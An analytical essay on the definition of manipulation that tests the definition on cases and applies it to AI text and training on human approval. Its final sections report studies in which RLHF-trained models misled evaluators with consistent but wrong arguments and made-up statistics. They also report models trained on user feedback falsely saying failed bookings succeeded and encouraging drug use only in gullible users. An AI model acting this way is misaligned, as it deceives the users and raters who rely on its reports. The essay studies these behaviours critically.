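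*Influence* also explains what is wrong with exploiting shortcuts. When people find that a rule of thumb keeps misleading them, they use it less and have to spend time on decisions that the rule used to settle. The fake interviews make honest reports of popularity less useful to everybody, so they harm even people who never buy the toothpaste.

### Exploitation without intentions

Whether an AI system's influence counts as manipulation depends on which version of the definition is used, because it is unclear whether a language model intends or knows anything. For example, a model might sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong, while its readers trust confident answers more. If this mismatch between confidence and accuracy is enough, the model's influence is manipulative no matter how it came to sound that way. If the influencer has to know about the mismatch, we have to decide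 whether a model can know such a thing, or else ask what its developer knows. If the developer's knowledge is what counts, a company could, oddly, turn its model's influence into manipulation without changing the output, just by measuring how often the confident answers are wrong, which gives it a good reason not to measure.

Under the exploitation condition, the verdict depends on why the model sounds confident. The "because" in that condition need not refer to anyone's intentions. A note in *Influence* describes rove beetles, which use smell and touch to get two species of ants to treat them as fellow ants. The ants feed and groom the beetle larvae and shelter the adults over the winter, while the beetles eat the ants' eggs and young. The beetles have these signals because beetles that fooled ants survived and bred, not because any beetle planned the deception.

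Selling techniques can spread in a similar way. Cialdini and a co-author argue that the procedures best at getting people to comply will "rise, persist, and accumulate." A new salesman who copies his most successful colleagues may pick up a trick that works through a mismatch without asking why it works. He uses it because it moves people, so he meets the exploitation condition, though he would not meet a knowledge requirement.

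The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whichever produce more of some behaviour, such as buying a product. Training a language model on human ratings works similarly. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer confident answers whether or not the answers are right, and the model sounds confident as a result, then it has that tone because the tone influences people. A designer could get the same result more directly by testing several styles on users and releasing the one they believed most.

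Other histories would not meet the condition. A model might sound confident only because it learned to write from encyclopaedias, which sound confident. It would be like the man with the deep voice. Or training might reward a confident tone only when a checker had found the answer correct, in which case the tone would be there because it indicated truth. Which history a given model has is an empirical question that one could, in principle, investigate by retraining the model with raters who ignored tone and seeing whether the confident tone disappeared.

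The raters are usually not the people who later use the model, so a tone that persuaded the raters exploits users only if it affects them in a similar way. The reason for keeping a cue can also differ from the reason it first appeared. If a developer finds that users put too much trust in a tone the model picked up from encyclopaedias, and keeps the tone because of that trust, it meets the exploitation condition from then on.

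Philosophers disagree about whether to call such cases manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions, including that manipulation needs no intention, that it does need intention and so these systems don't manipulate, and that they manipulate in a looser sense or exert a "manipulation-like" influence. Another is that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care to avoid manipulative methods. The choice between "manipulation" and "manipulation-like" seems to be mostly about words. Blame is a separate matter, because one can blame a company for what it selects even though nobody blames the beetle.

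### Rival accounts

In a 2025 book, Noggle proposed the mistake account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Relying too much on a cue looks like the first kind of mistake, so the proposed definition may pick out only one type of the manipulation Noggle describes. The proposed definition has the advantage that one can identify the mistake by comparing how much a person relies on a cue with how valid the cue is, but it does not cover pressure.

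The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a doubt about whether the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulated people often feel violated. A mismatch alone would have the same problem, since 30 points of excess reliance on fluency is little reason to feel violated. The exploitation condition helps explain the feeling, because it means that the person's error is the reason the technique is used. Cialdini's point about the damage to everyone else's shortcuts also helps.

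Gorin's view is closer to the argument's wording. For beliefs, the proposed definition can specify which reasons manipulation fails to track. These reasons are evidence, and a cue's validity measures how much evidence the cue provides.

Massimo Renzo's theory is about reasons for action. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second case is similar to that of the schoolteacher who believes a true finding because of its tone. Like Levy, Renzo thinks manipulators use people's rational capacities rather than bypass them.

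Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect a person's deliberation for the worse. This raises the question of what the deliberation should be compared with. Douglas distinguishes influences that make people less rational from influences that harness irrationality they would have shown anyway. If a chatbot's readers already trust anything fluent, the chatbot may only harness that habit. On one reading of Hanna's suggestion, its influence would then not be manipulative, because the readers would have thought no better without it. The proposed definition can count it as manipulative, which seems preferable because con artists mostly exploit weaknesses their victims already have.

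Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons for it. Klenk explains this as meaning that the manipulator would have chosen the method even if it did not reveal reasons to her. This condition is very close to the first of the two questions for testing exploitation, but Klenk doesn't require that the method actually fail to reveal reasons. On Klenk's account, an advertiser who reports honest sales figures is therefore manipulating shoppers if she would have reported them whether or not they were any guide to quality, even though she gives shoppers good evidence.

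Klenk can accept this because he doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of criticism, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. Someone who wants the word to imply that something has probably gone wrong has a reason to require a mismatch as well. Klenk could reply that the advertiser's figures are good evidence only by accident, so she deserves no credit for it. Suppose she reports honest sales figures this year and invented ones next year, without caring either year whether they indicate quality. She is a manipulator in both years on Klenk's account, but only in the second on the proposed definition.

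## Cases that test the definition

The three versions of the definition (a mismatch alone, a mismatch the influencer knows about, and a mismatch plus the exploitation condition) differ most in how they classify people who mislead others without meaning to.

Suppose an economist goes on television every week to predict house prices. He nearly always sounds sure, though he has never checked his record. His firm predictions come true no more often than his few hesitant ones, but viewers believe the firm ones more. If this mismatch between confidence and accuracy is enough for manipulation, he has been manipulating his viewers for years, but he hasn't if he also has to know about it. He doesn't meet the exploitation condition either, because he would sound just as sure if nobody believed him.

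The first verdict is hard to accept. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares accusing a sincere person of manipulation to accusing someone of lying when he is honestly mistaken. Viewers can fairly complain that the economist is careless. They may have a stronger complaint against his producer if she books him instead of a more cautious colleague because viewers find certainty convincing. Her choice would then meet the exploitation condition, even though his manner doesn't.

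In this paper Noggle holds that people manipulate when they try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they themselves consider ideal for that person. On this view, sincere influence is never manipulative. A racist who stirs up fears that he shares is not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. Gillian Brock suggested the counterexample of an advertiser who believes in her product but sells it by non-rational means. Noggle replies that her influence is not manipulative because she is sincere.

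The proposed definition gives a different answer if the advertiser dresses an actor in a lab coat because viewers trust lab coats. Her faith in the toothpaste doesn't make the coat evidence that the toothpaste is good. Noggle would object that it makes little sense to forbid manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it, and that the advertiser may not know how much viewers trust the coat. But she knows why she hired the actor, which gives her a reason to find out how much they trust it.

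### The borrowed suit

The applicant who dresses up for one interview is a harder case, because he does wear the suit to make an impression. If nearly everybody wears one and the interviewer knows it, she will give it little weight. There is then no mismatch, and no version of the definition counts the suit as manipulation. (She may still learn something from the applicant who turns up in tracksuit bottoms.)

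But suppose she thinks an expensive suit is a sign of competence, and an applicant who has heard this borrows one from his brother. Now there is a mismatch, he knows about it, and he wears the suit only because it works on her. All three versions count this as manipulation, which sounds harsh. One reply is that manipulation can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that trickery in games may not be wrong at all. Another reply is that the suit may only offset a different mistake. If the interviewer would have marked him down too far for his own shabby jacket, the borrowed suit brings her opinion of him closer to the truth. But this defends only applicants who are better than they look. For the rest, the verdict is probably correct and sounds harsh mainly because the offence is so small.

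### Manipulating someone into a true belief

A doctor believes that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle. She isn't certain, but he panics at the word "probably", so she tells him she is certain. He believes her, and she turns out to be right. If she does this with every anxious patient, however sure she is, her apparent certainty doesn't indicate whether she is right. All three versions then count her as manipulating these patients, including the ones who end up with true beliefs.

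Suppose instead that she feigns certainty only when she is at least 95% sure. Her firm statements are then nearly always true, and she wouldn't make one about a pain that worried her. Her tone is good evidence of what is wrong with him, but he also takes it as a sign that no doubt remains, which it isn't. She therefore manipulates his belief about the doubt but not his belief about the muscle. This matters if he would have asked for a scan on hearing that there was a 5% chance of something else. A verdict on whether she manipulates him therefore has to specify the criterion as well as the cue.

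The best defence of the doctor who feigns certainty is that she did it for her patient's sake. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who uses a framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to make a choice that fits the patient's own considered judgements. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not even slightly wrong, because the patient is responding poorly to reasons and her own reasons support the choice. The proposed definition is compatible with that view, since it doesn't make all manipulation wrong. The defence is weaker for the doctor who feigns certainty, because a frightened man can usually still take in a probability if someone explains it calmly.

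People can also steer someone towards the truth by leaving things out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position, mistakenly in her view, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and thinks it wrongs Bob, partly because it wouldn't work if he knew about it.

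Anna gives Bob only accurate and relevant reasons, but she says nothing about the other side. Breakey says that people who argue for a view usually present themselves as giving the complete case, so Bob can take Anna's silence as a cue that she knows of nothing important against her view. This cue is unreliable, and she stays silent because of its effect on him. The definition therefore covers her if the criterion is whether contrary evidence exists, not whether her conclusion is true.

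### Pressure and the limit to belief

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure can all work without an unreliable cue. A parent who buys a child a phone at the twentieth request hasn't come to believe anything new about phones. In an example of Noggle's, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, she wants Lebanese food, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. She already knows his preference, but he wants sympathy to make her give it more weight than it deserves on her night.

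Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who can afford to live in an expensive city only by taking a room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. He hates drinking but joins in to keep the room. If he is right that he would otherwise lose his place, nothing has misled him. It is also unclear whether he acts against his better judgement, as Noggle's mistake account would require, since keeping a room he can afford may be worth a few unpleasant evenings.

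None of the three versions covers these people. Some pressure does involve a mismatch. Klenk also describes Mark, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has cooked. If he often makes such threats but never means them, and she still believes him, he is exploiting an unreliable cue. But if he does mean them, she has judged the danger correctly and he is still manipulating her.

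The definition states only a sufficient condition, so these cases don't refute it, but they raise the question of whether it could be extended to cover them. Gretel gives Hansel's wish more weight than it warrants, which resembles relying on a cue more than its validity warrants. Their agreement to take turns even provides a standard for how much weight the wish should get. Desires and emotions usually have no such standard, so applying "mismatch" to them would be little more than a metaphor. One can check which of a hundred claims are true, but there is no similar record of how much a friend's disappointment ought to count. Noggle admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, which is one reason he measures manipulation against the influencer's own view of what is ideal.

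It therefore seems better to limit the definition to beliefs. Manipulation through pressure then needs a separate account, and we have to explain why it shares a name with manipulation of beliefs. The two may have little in common, which would fit the doubts about defining manipulation that Shlomo Cohen raises in *An Elusive Concept* (2025).

Influence on a choice still falls within the limit when it works through a belief. In one of Gorin's cases, Dr Rasmussin has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, an expensive treatment because he thinks others would benefit more. She is determined to have it. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she "refuses" a treatment he was never going to provide. Suppose doctors usually mention deaths first when they think a treatment would be bad for the patient.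 The wording is then normally a cue to the patient's interests. Rasmussin uses it for other reasons, and so manipulates her belief about whether the treatment would be good for her.

In one of Parmer's cases, a grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance, knowing that many customers take the first thing that is good enough. The better snacks are by the tills. Parmer thinks the customers may be reasoning well, and that the grocer manipulates them by relying on that reasoning. If they take the front display as a recommendation, this can count as manipulation under the definition. But if they are simply happy to stop looking, the case falls outside the definition's limit because the grocer has not manipulated any of their beliefs. The objection then has to be to his control over what they buy.

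### Good arguments from people who don't care about them

Gorin mainly argues against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. Some of his cases involve reliable cues or sound arguments. They count against the claim that manipulating someone's beliefs always requires exploiting a shortcut where its cue is unreliable, but they can't refute the claim that doing so is sufficient for manipulation.

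In Gorin's case "Election", a presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes scripture in his speeches, although he doubts that God exists. Gorin uses the case to argue against the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether. It works well because Jones needs his voters to reason from the quotations to the conclusion that he is like them.

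It isn't a counterexample to the proposed definition, though. Quoting scripture suggests that a speaker shares the voters' faith, and among people in general it is perhaps a good cue. But Jones would quote scripture whatever he believed, so the cue is worthless in his speeches. The voters rely on it anyway, and he uses it because it moves them. All three versions count him as a manipulator. A defender of Jones might say that he will keep every promise he makes to these voters, so the quotations correctly predict his policies. In that case they wouldn't mislead voters who care only about policy, but voters who want a president who shares their faith would still be wrong about him.

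Klenk's example of a politician who "hijacks" reason is more difficult. She doesn't care about the environment at all, but she notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters because she chose her arguments for their effect and not for the reasons they reveal. On the proposed definition, she doesn't manipulate their beliefs about the environment, since her arguments give them good grounds for those beliefs.

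Klenk could reply that the voters would feel used if they found out. But that is presumably because they took her fine speeches as a sign that she would fight for the rivers once in office. If so, there was a mismatch after all, and it concerned her commitment. Suppose she had begun every speech by admitting that she didn't care about rivers and then explained why her listeners should. Her motive and arguments would be the same, but it would be odd to call her a manipulator. This suggests that the false impression, not her indifference, made the original case look like manipulation.

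Gorin's "Global Warming" has a similar structure. Candidate Green cares only about cutting emissions, which she knows won't win her the election, so she adopts popular policies on everything else and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these policies may be the correct ones. Once elected, Green aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. The voters had good reasons to support the popular policies. But people normally take what a candidate campaigns on as a cue to what she will do in office, and Green's campaign was an unreliable cue.

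In "Trust Me", a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To prepare, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticises other people for lying. Then he unexpectedly has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you throughout, even with the sound arguments. But you have good reasons for whatever you believe because of those arguments. You also believe that he is trustworthy, based on his record. Among people who are honest now so that they can lie later, a good record is a terrible guide to future honesty, and he still belongs to that group even though he left before he could lie. He therefore manipulated your trust, but not your opinions on the matters he argued about. Gorin would answer that you had good reason to trust him, since he never did lie to you. But a cue's validity depends on more than one outcome.

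The definition can't deal with "Lucrative Suicide" in this way. Jacques believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, intending him to kill himself. After reflecting for some time, Jacques does. If James hides the best replies to those arguments while posing as a frank adviser, he is doing what Anna did to Bob. But if he presents both sides fairly, Jacques's new belief doesn't rest on an unreliable cue. James's conduct would be just as terrible if he openly admitted that he wanted the money, whereas the politician's confession seemed to remove the problem. This suggests that James's conduct is wrong because he is trying to bring about his cousin's death, not because he manipulates a belief. Anyone who is sure that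 it is manipulation must conclude that the definition misses this case.

### Knowing that a cue is worthless

A woman may know that fluency is no guide to whether a chatbot's answers are true and still find the well-written ones more convincing. The mismatch remains because fluency influences her more than its reliability warrants. If a developer chose the style because users believe answers written that way, the exploitation condition also holds, and she is manipulated despite knowing that the cue is unreliable.

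This seems right. Noggle points out that people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and be manipulated all the same.

Breakey offers a reason to disagree. A charge of manipulation is harder to sustain if you know that someone will withhold evidence, because you can decide whether to listen and can look for the rest elsewhere. But this assumes that knowing about a cue lets people discount it. Parmer, writing about nudges, called it an open question whether people's own reasons against using a heuristic stop them from using it, and he knew of no study that had tested this directly. A notice under every answer saying that the model makes mistakes would remove the mismatch only if it changed how much people relied on the style.

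Finding an answer convincing is also different from believing it. The two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them, but those people don't believe the lines are unequal. If the woman finds the fluent answer convincing but then checks it as carefully as any other, the style has affected how the answer strikes her but not what she believes. The only way to tell whether it has affected her beliefs is to look at what she accepts and what she does.

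### If all text becomes fluent

The most difficult objection concerns a change in the environment. Suppose that fluency used to be a fairly good sign of accuracy because people who wrote well tended to know their subject. AI then lets anybody produce fluent text about anything, and fluency stops being a reliable sign of accuracy everywhere. (How far this has happened is an empirical question.) Readers still trust fluent writing for a while, and a careful historian goes on polishing her chapters as she always has. If a mismatch between readers' trust in fluency and its reliability is enough for manipulation, she has become a manipulator because other people used AI. If she also has to know about the mismatch, she becomes one when she learns of it.

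Under the exploitation condition, whether she is manipulating her readers depends on why she polishes her prose. If she does it to make her argument easier to follow, she would still do it even if it made nobody more likely to believe her, and the condition isn't met. But many honest writers polish partly because they want to be believed, and it would be strange to count them all as manipulators.

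One could also conclude the opposite, that nobody manipulates anyone by writing well. Once every text is fluent, fluency can't make one text more convincing than another, and readers may eventually stop relying on it. The conclusion is right once they have stopped. Until then, whether fluent writing manipulates them depends on which environment one uses to judge whether they rely on fluency too much.

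One option is to measure a cue's reliability in the environment where the reader learned to trust it. This has some appeal, because a reader who trusts fluency for reasons that used to be good doesn't seem to be thinking badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes a more extreme case, in which a person has the same beliefs as you but is massively deceived. Many philosophers feel that her beliefs are no less justified than yours, although her ways of forming them are unreliable where she is. Some philosophers who tie justification to reliability have responded by measuring reliability in normal worlds or in the believer's home world.

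This may be a good standard for deciding whether the reader is to blame, but it is a poor one for identifying manipulation. People learned to trust white coats by dealing with real doctors, so by this standard the impostor's patients would rely on his coat no more than they should, and he wouldn't be manipulating them. Most con artists wouldn't count as manipulators for the same reason. The standard also fails for people who learned a habit somewhere unusual. If a child grew up among people who happened to be right whenever they sounded certain, nobody could ever manipulate her by sounding certain.

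Judging a cue by its reliability in the present environment works better for the impostor, because his coat is worthless as a cue now, however reliable coats were when his patients were young. This also resembles a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a justified belief must come from processes that are reliable in the kind of environment where the person formed it. The historian is a problem for this reading, because if the present environment is everything that people now read, she counts as a manipulator just as the worst website does.

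The charge disappears if we limit the environment to the source's own messages, as with the impostor. Suppose the reader from the invented example, who is 80% confident in fluent claims and 50% confident in clumsy ones, reads both the historian and a website that produces articles by the thousand. Everything in both sources is fluent, so fluency has no defined validity within either, but we can still compare the reader's confidence with each source's record. If 95% of the historian's claims are true, fluency hasn't made the reader too confident in them. If only 40% of the website's claims are true, the reader is 40 percentage points too confident in those, and 30 of the points are due to the style. The website's owner, who chose the style because it makes people believe the articles, is manipulating the reader. The historian isn't, even if she polishes her prose in order to be believed.

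This answer depends on where we draw the boundaries of the environment, and a critic may suspect that redrawing them can produce any verdict. Reliability theories of justification face the same trouble, called the generality problem, which Ernest Sosa discusses in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*. One way to limit the choice is to group messages by the policy that put the cue there. The website's owner gives every article the same polish, checked or not, so all the articles belong together, and the owner can't defend the site by pointing to the few accurate ones. The impostor's diagnoses form a group for the same reason, as do the good deeds of people who are building trust in order to abuse it. This rule won't settle every case, since one can describe a policy more or less broadly, but it stops people from choosing the group to suit the verdict.

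A third possibility is to ask what the target could reasonably expect. Breakey's definition of rational manipulation requires that the listener have no compelling reason to expect the speaker to withhold evidence. An explicit warning can provide such a reason, as when a court tells jurors that the rules keep some information from them. The speaker's role can too, since nobody expects a salesman to list the competitor's advantages. An openly hostile argument also gives the listener reason to expect omissions, as do the speaker's known values and expertise. For example, someone who asks a scientist about vaccines can't expect her to bring up conspiracy theories.

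The standard explains why it sounds harsh to call the borrowed suit manipulative, since interviewers should expect applicants to look better than usual. It also fits the idea that readers' grounds for complaint change as they learn what AI can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's list of features that make an influence more manipulative includes how far it departs from what one would expect in the situation.

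A definition that depends on what people could reasonably expect, though, excludes notorious manipulators. If fake reviews became so common that every sensible shopper expected them, a seller could post them without manipulating anyone, even if the reviews still worked. The people most likely to fall for them would have the least protection, because they "should have known". Breakey partly avoids this by requiring a compelling reason, so that a speaker can still manipulate when expectations are unclear. Deciding what someone could reasonably expect also involves deciding what she was entitled to, which brings back the kind of moral judgement that the definition was supposed to avoid.

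Klenk thinks expectations help to determine whether manipulation is wrong. He doubts that they determine whether an influence is manipulative, since parents, lovers and bantering friends can manipulate one another where nobody expects to hear reasons. Klenk's view gives plausible verdicts about the website if we also use the present environment as the standard for a mismatch. A reader who has heard that anyone can now produce a polished article has less to complain about than one who hasn't, but the owner has manipulated both if the polish still makes them believe what they read.

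## How AI-generated text separates cues from accuracy

The careful historian got into difficulty because fluent writing had stopped being a sign of accuracy. AI can cause this by letting people who know nothing about a subject write as smoothly as people who understand it. Training can also cause it, since developers train language models on people's approval, and people approve of some wrong answers because they look right.

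### Why a cue can depend on its cost

A cue that people produce on purpose, such as a well-written answer, can be informative because some people can produce it more easily than others. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory of signalling in 1973, and economists have since applied it mostly to education.

Suppose 100 experts and 100 guessers answer questions on a website. An expert can write a polished answer in 10 minutes. A guesser would need an hour because she would have to look up the terms. Readers believe polished answers, and any contributor will spend up to 30 minutes to be believed. So the experts polish their answers and the guessers post rough ones. If the experts are right 90% of the time and the guessers 40%, polished answers are right 50 percentage points more often than rough ones. Readers can use this cue without knowing anything about the subject or why the cue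 works.

Then a chatbot arrives that can polish anyone's answer in one minute. The guessers start using it, because a polished answer is worth 30 minutes of work to them. Every answer on the site is now polished, and 65% are still right. A reader who is still 90% confident in polished answers is now 25 percentage points too confident, and she can no longer tell the experts from the guessers.

Polish worked as a cue because polishing took some writers longer than others, not because it took a long time. If it took everyone 10 minutes, everyone would do it, and if it took everyone 40, no one would, so polish wouldn't distinguish one writer from another.

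Polish is useless as a sign of accuracy when a chatbot makes it easy for everyone to produce, and it becomes a bad sign if the people who know least use the chatbot most. Suppose the chatbot writes more smoothly than any expert, and all 100 guessers use it but only 50 of the 100 experts do. Of the 150 smoothest answers, 85 are right, which is 57%. The 50 plainer answers all come from experts, and 90% of them are right.

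### Job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the idea that effort makes a cue reliable. They studied Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. A language model scored how closely each proposal addressed the job. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent on a proposal, but the site's click records showed it. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, proposals that took longer were more closely tailored to the job, even among proposals by the same person. The average time spent was only about a minute and a half.

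Employers relied on tailoring as a cue: a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average winning bid was $113. They had reason to rely on it, because each extra point on the 18-point tailoring scale went with a chance 1.7 percentage points higher that the person they hired would finish the job with a five-star rating.

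By the spring of 2024, tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, but the time an applicant had spent on the proposal still did, almost as well as before. Careful applicants were still better, but they could no longer be identified by how tailored their proposals were. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that had taken longer were less tailored, perhaps because some applicants edited the tool's draft while others sent it unchanged.

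Employers still valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at about $15. Galdin and Silbert thus measured both the cue's validity and employers' reliance on it, and their figures suggest a mismatch, though its size is uncertain. The later estimate of validity rests on 1,659 hires, few enough that some of the old relation may have survived undetected, and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. Employers also supplied the ratings, and they may have been more generous to people whose proposals they liked.

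If there was a mismatch, applicants who pressed the button because tailored proposals win jobs met the proposed definition of manipulation, as did the applicant who borrowed his brother's suit. Someone who pressed it because she finds English hard to write was not exploiting anything, even if the employer drew the same wrong conclusion from her letter.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same site over eight months of 2023, before and after it launched its AI tool in April. They measured tailoring in 5.8 million bids by the overlap of important words between the cover letter and the job post. Before the launch, employers were more likely to open a private chat, which the study counts as a callback, with applicants whose letters were better tailored. After the launch, the gain in callbacks from a given amount of tailoring fell by 52%, and tailoring was no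 longer related to job offers.

Callbacks and offers are employers' decisions, so this drop shows that employers relied on tailoring less, but not how well tailoring still indicated a good worker. Employers may have discounted the cue too little, as Galdin and Silbert's figures suggest, or too much.

The employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and applicants who hadn't used it also lost out. The gain from tailoring fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool, though some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead. The fake interviews Cialdini describes harm honest advertisers in the same way. Employers who had hired on the site before cut their reliance on tailoring by about half, compared with a little over a quarter for those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change more readily because they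 remembered what earlier applications looked like.

### Scientific papers

In scientific writing, the relation between one cue, the complexity of the writing, and quality seems to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether the authors had used a language model. They calculated complexity from sentence length and the number of syllables per word.

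Among papers posted since 2023 without signs of AI help, the more complex ones were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with such signs, the more complex ones were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. This may be because authors with less to report let AI do more of the writing.

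The study uses publication as a stand-in for quality, which is awkward here because reviewers read the prose before they judge the paper. If reviewers took complex writing as a sign of merit, some of the positive relation between complexity and publication in the unassisted papers would reflect their reliance on the cue, not its validity. Reviewers may also have recognised machine-written prose and marked it down. A record of which papers' findings held up would be a better test. The data also end in June 2024, before models that reason at length were available.

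Good English was never an entirely fair cue to good science, because how easily a researcher writes it depends on her first language as well as on how carefully she thinks. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they began using language models, depending on the archive. The increase was larger for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions than for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the first group had presumably been doing better work than readers would have guessed from their English. The loss of a cue can therefore help people whom reviewers used to misjudge by it, even as it makes reviewing harder.

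### Paying for mistakes

Anyone can sound confident, yet confidence is often a fair guide to what people know. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) attributes this to reputation, which suffers when a person sounds sure of a claim that turns out to be false. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are hard to fool, partly because they are good at judging speakers. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers but thinks it doesn't apply to models trained to produce what readers like. In Kubsch's view, the "cue ecology" is broken because people can still evaluate sources, but the cues they rely on are no longer informative.

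Kubsch's paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment of its own. A possible objection is that AI companies also have reputations and lose customers if their models are wrong too often. This gives them some reason to reduce the overall error rate, but much less reason to adjust the tone of any particular wrong answer, since many users never discover the error. During training, the closest thing to a penalty for a mistake is a low rating, which requires a rater to notice the mistake.

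### What training on approval rewards

Developers usually train language models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and at first sounds confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. Hurried raters approve 90% of confident right answers, 60% of confident wrong ones and 20% of hesitant wrong ones, so the model's average approval is 55%. If it starts sounding confident about everything, its approval rises to 75% while its accuracy stays at 50%, and raters can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones by how confident they sound.

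Being right also raises approval, but in this example it does so less than sounding confident. Once the model always sounds sure, raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% adds only three points. If raters caught every mistake, a confident wrong answer would earn no more approval than a hesitant one. How far training separates a cue from accuracy therefore depends on how well raters can check the answers.

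In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. One small model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers used two different reward models for the questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because the students mostly checked programs by writing simple tests.

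| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that earlier judges had believed | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three. The outputs suggest that consistent arguments and convincing evidence had become less reliable signs of a correct answer. Before training, the model sometimes contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, starting out in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent even when they were wrong. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics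 the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

These results need a large qualification. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, examined the code behind the study. During training, the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, which left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could not assess whether the answers were correct.

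Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training for one of the three settings, which was based on chatbot users' preferences. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they still think training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

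Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic because human evaluators often lack the time or information to check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model should have to answer questions about passages it couldn't see. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training and better evidence about the extreme case where the reward can depend on how persuasive an answer is but hardly at all on whether it is right.

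### Training on users and on persuasion

Users are often less able to check a model's output than paid raters are. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book things such as flights, and the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They rated the model badly if it reported the error, and during training it began telling them that the booking had gone through. Such a message is normally an excellent cue that a booking exists, but here the model sent it because of the rating it earned.

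When another AI model filtered such lies out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In another setting, simulated users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them were gullible and would reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice, so its advice was nearly always sound when judged over all users. Even a single model can therefore be too broad an environment for the definition of manipulation, because its reassurances may be reliable for most people and worthless for the few it treats differently.

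Another model family, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after this kind of training. But other language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues designed those users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that training can find such weaknesses where they exist, but they don't measure how common those weaknesses are among real people.

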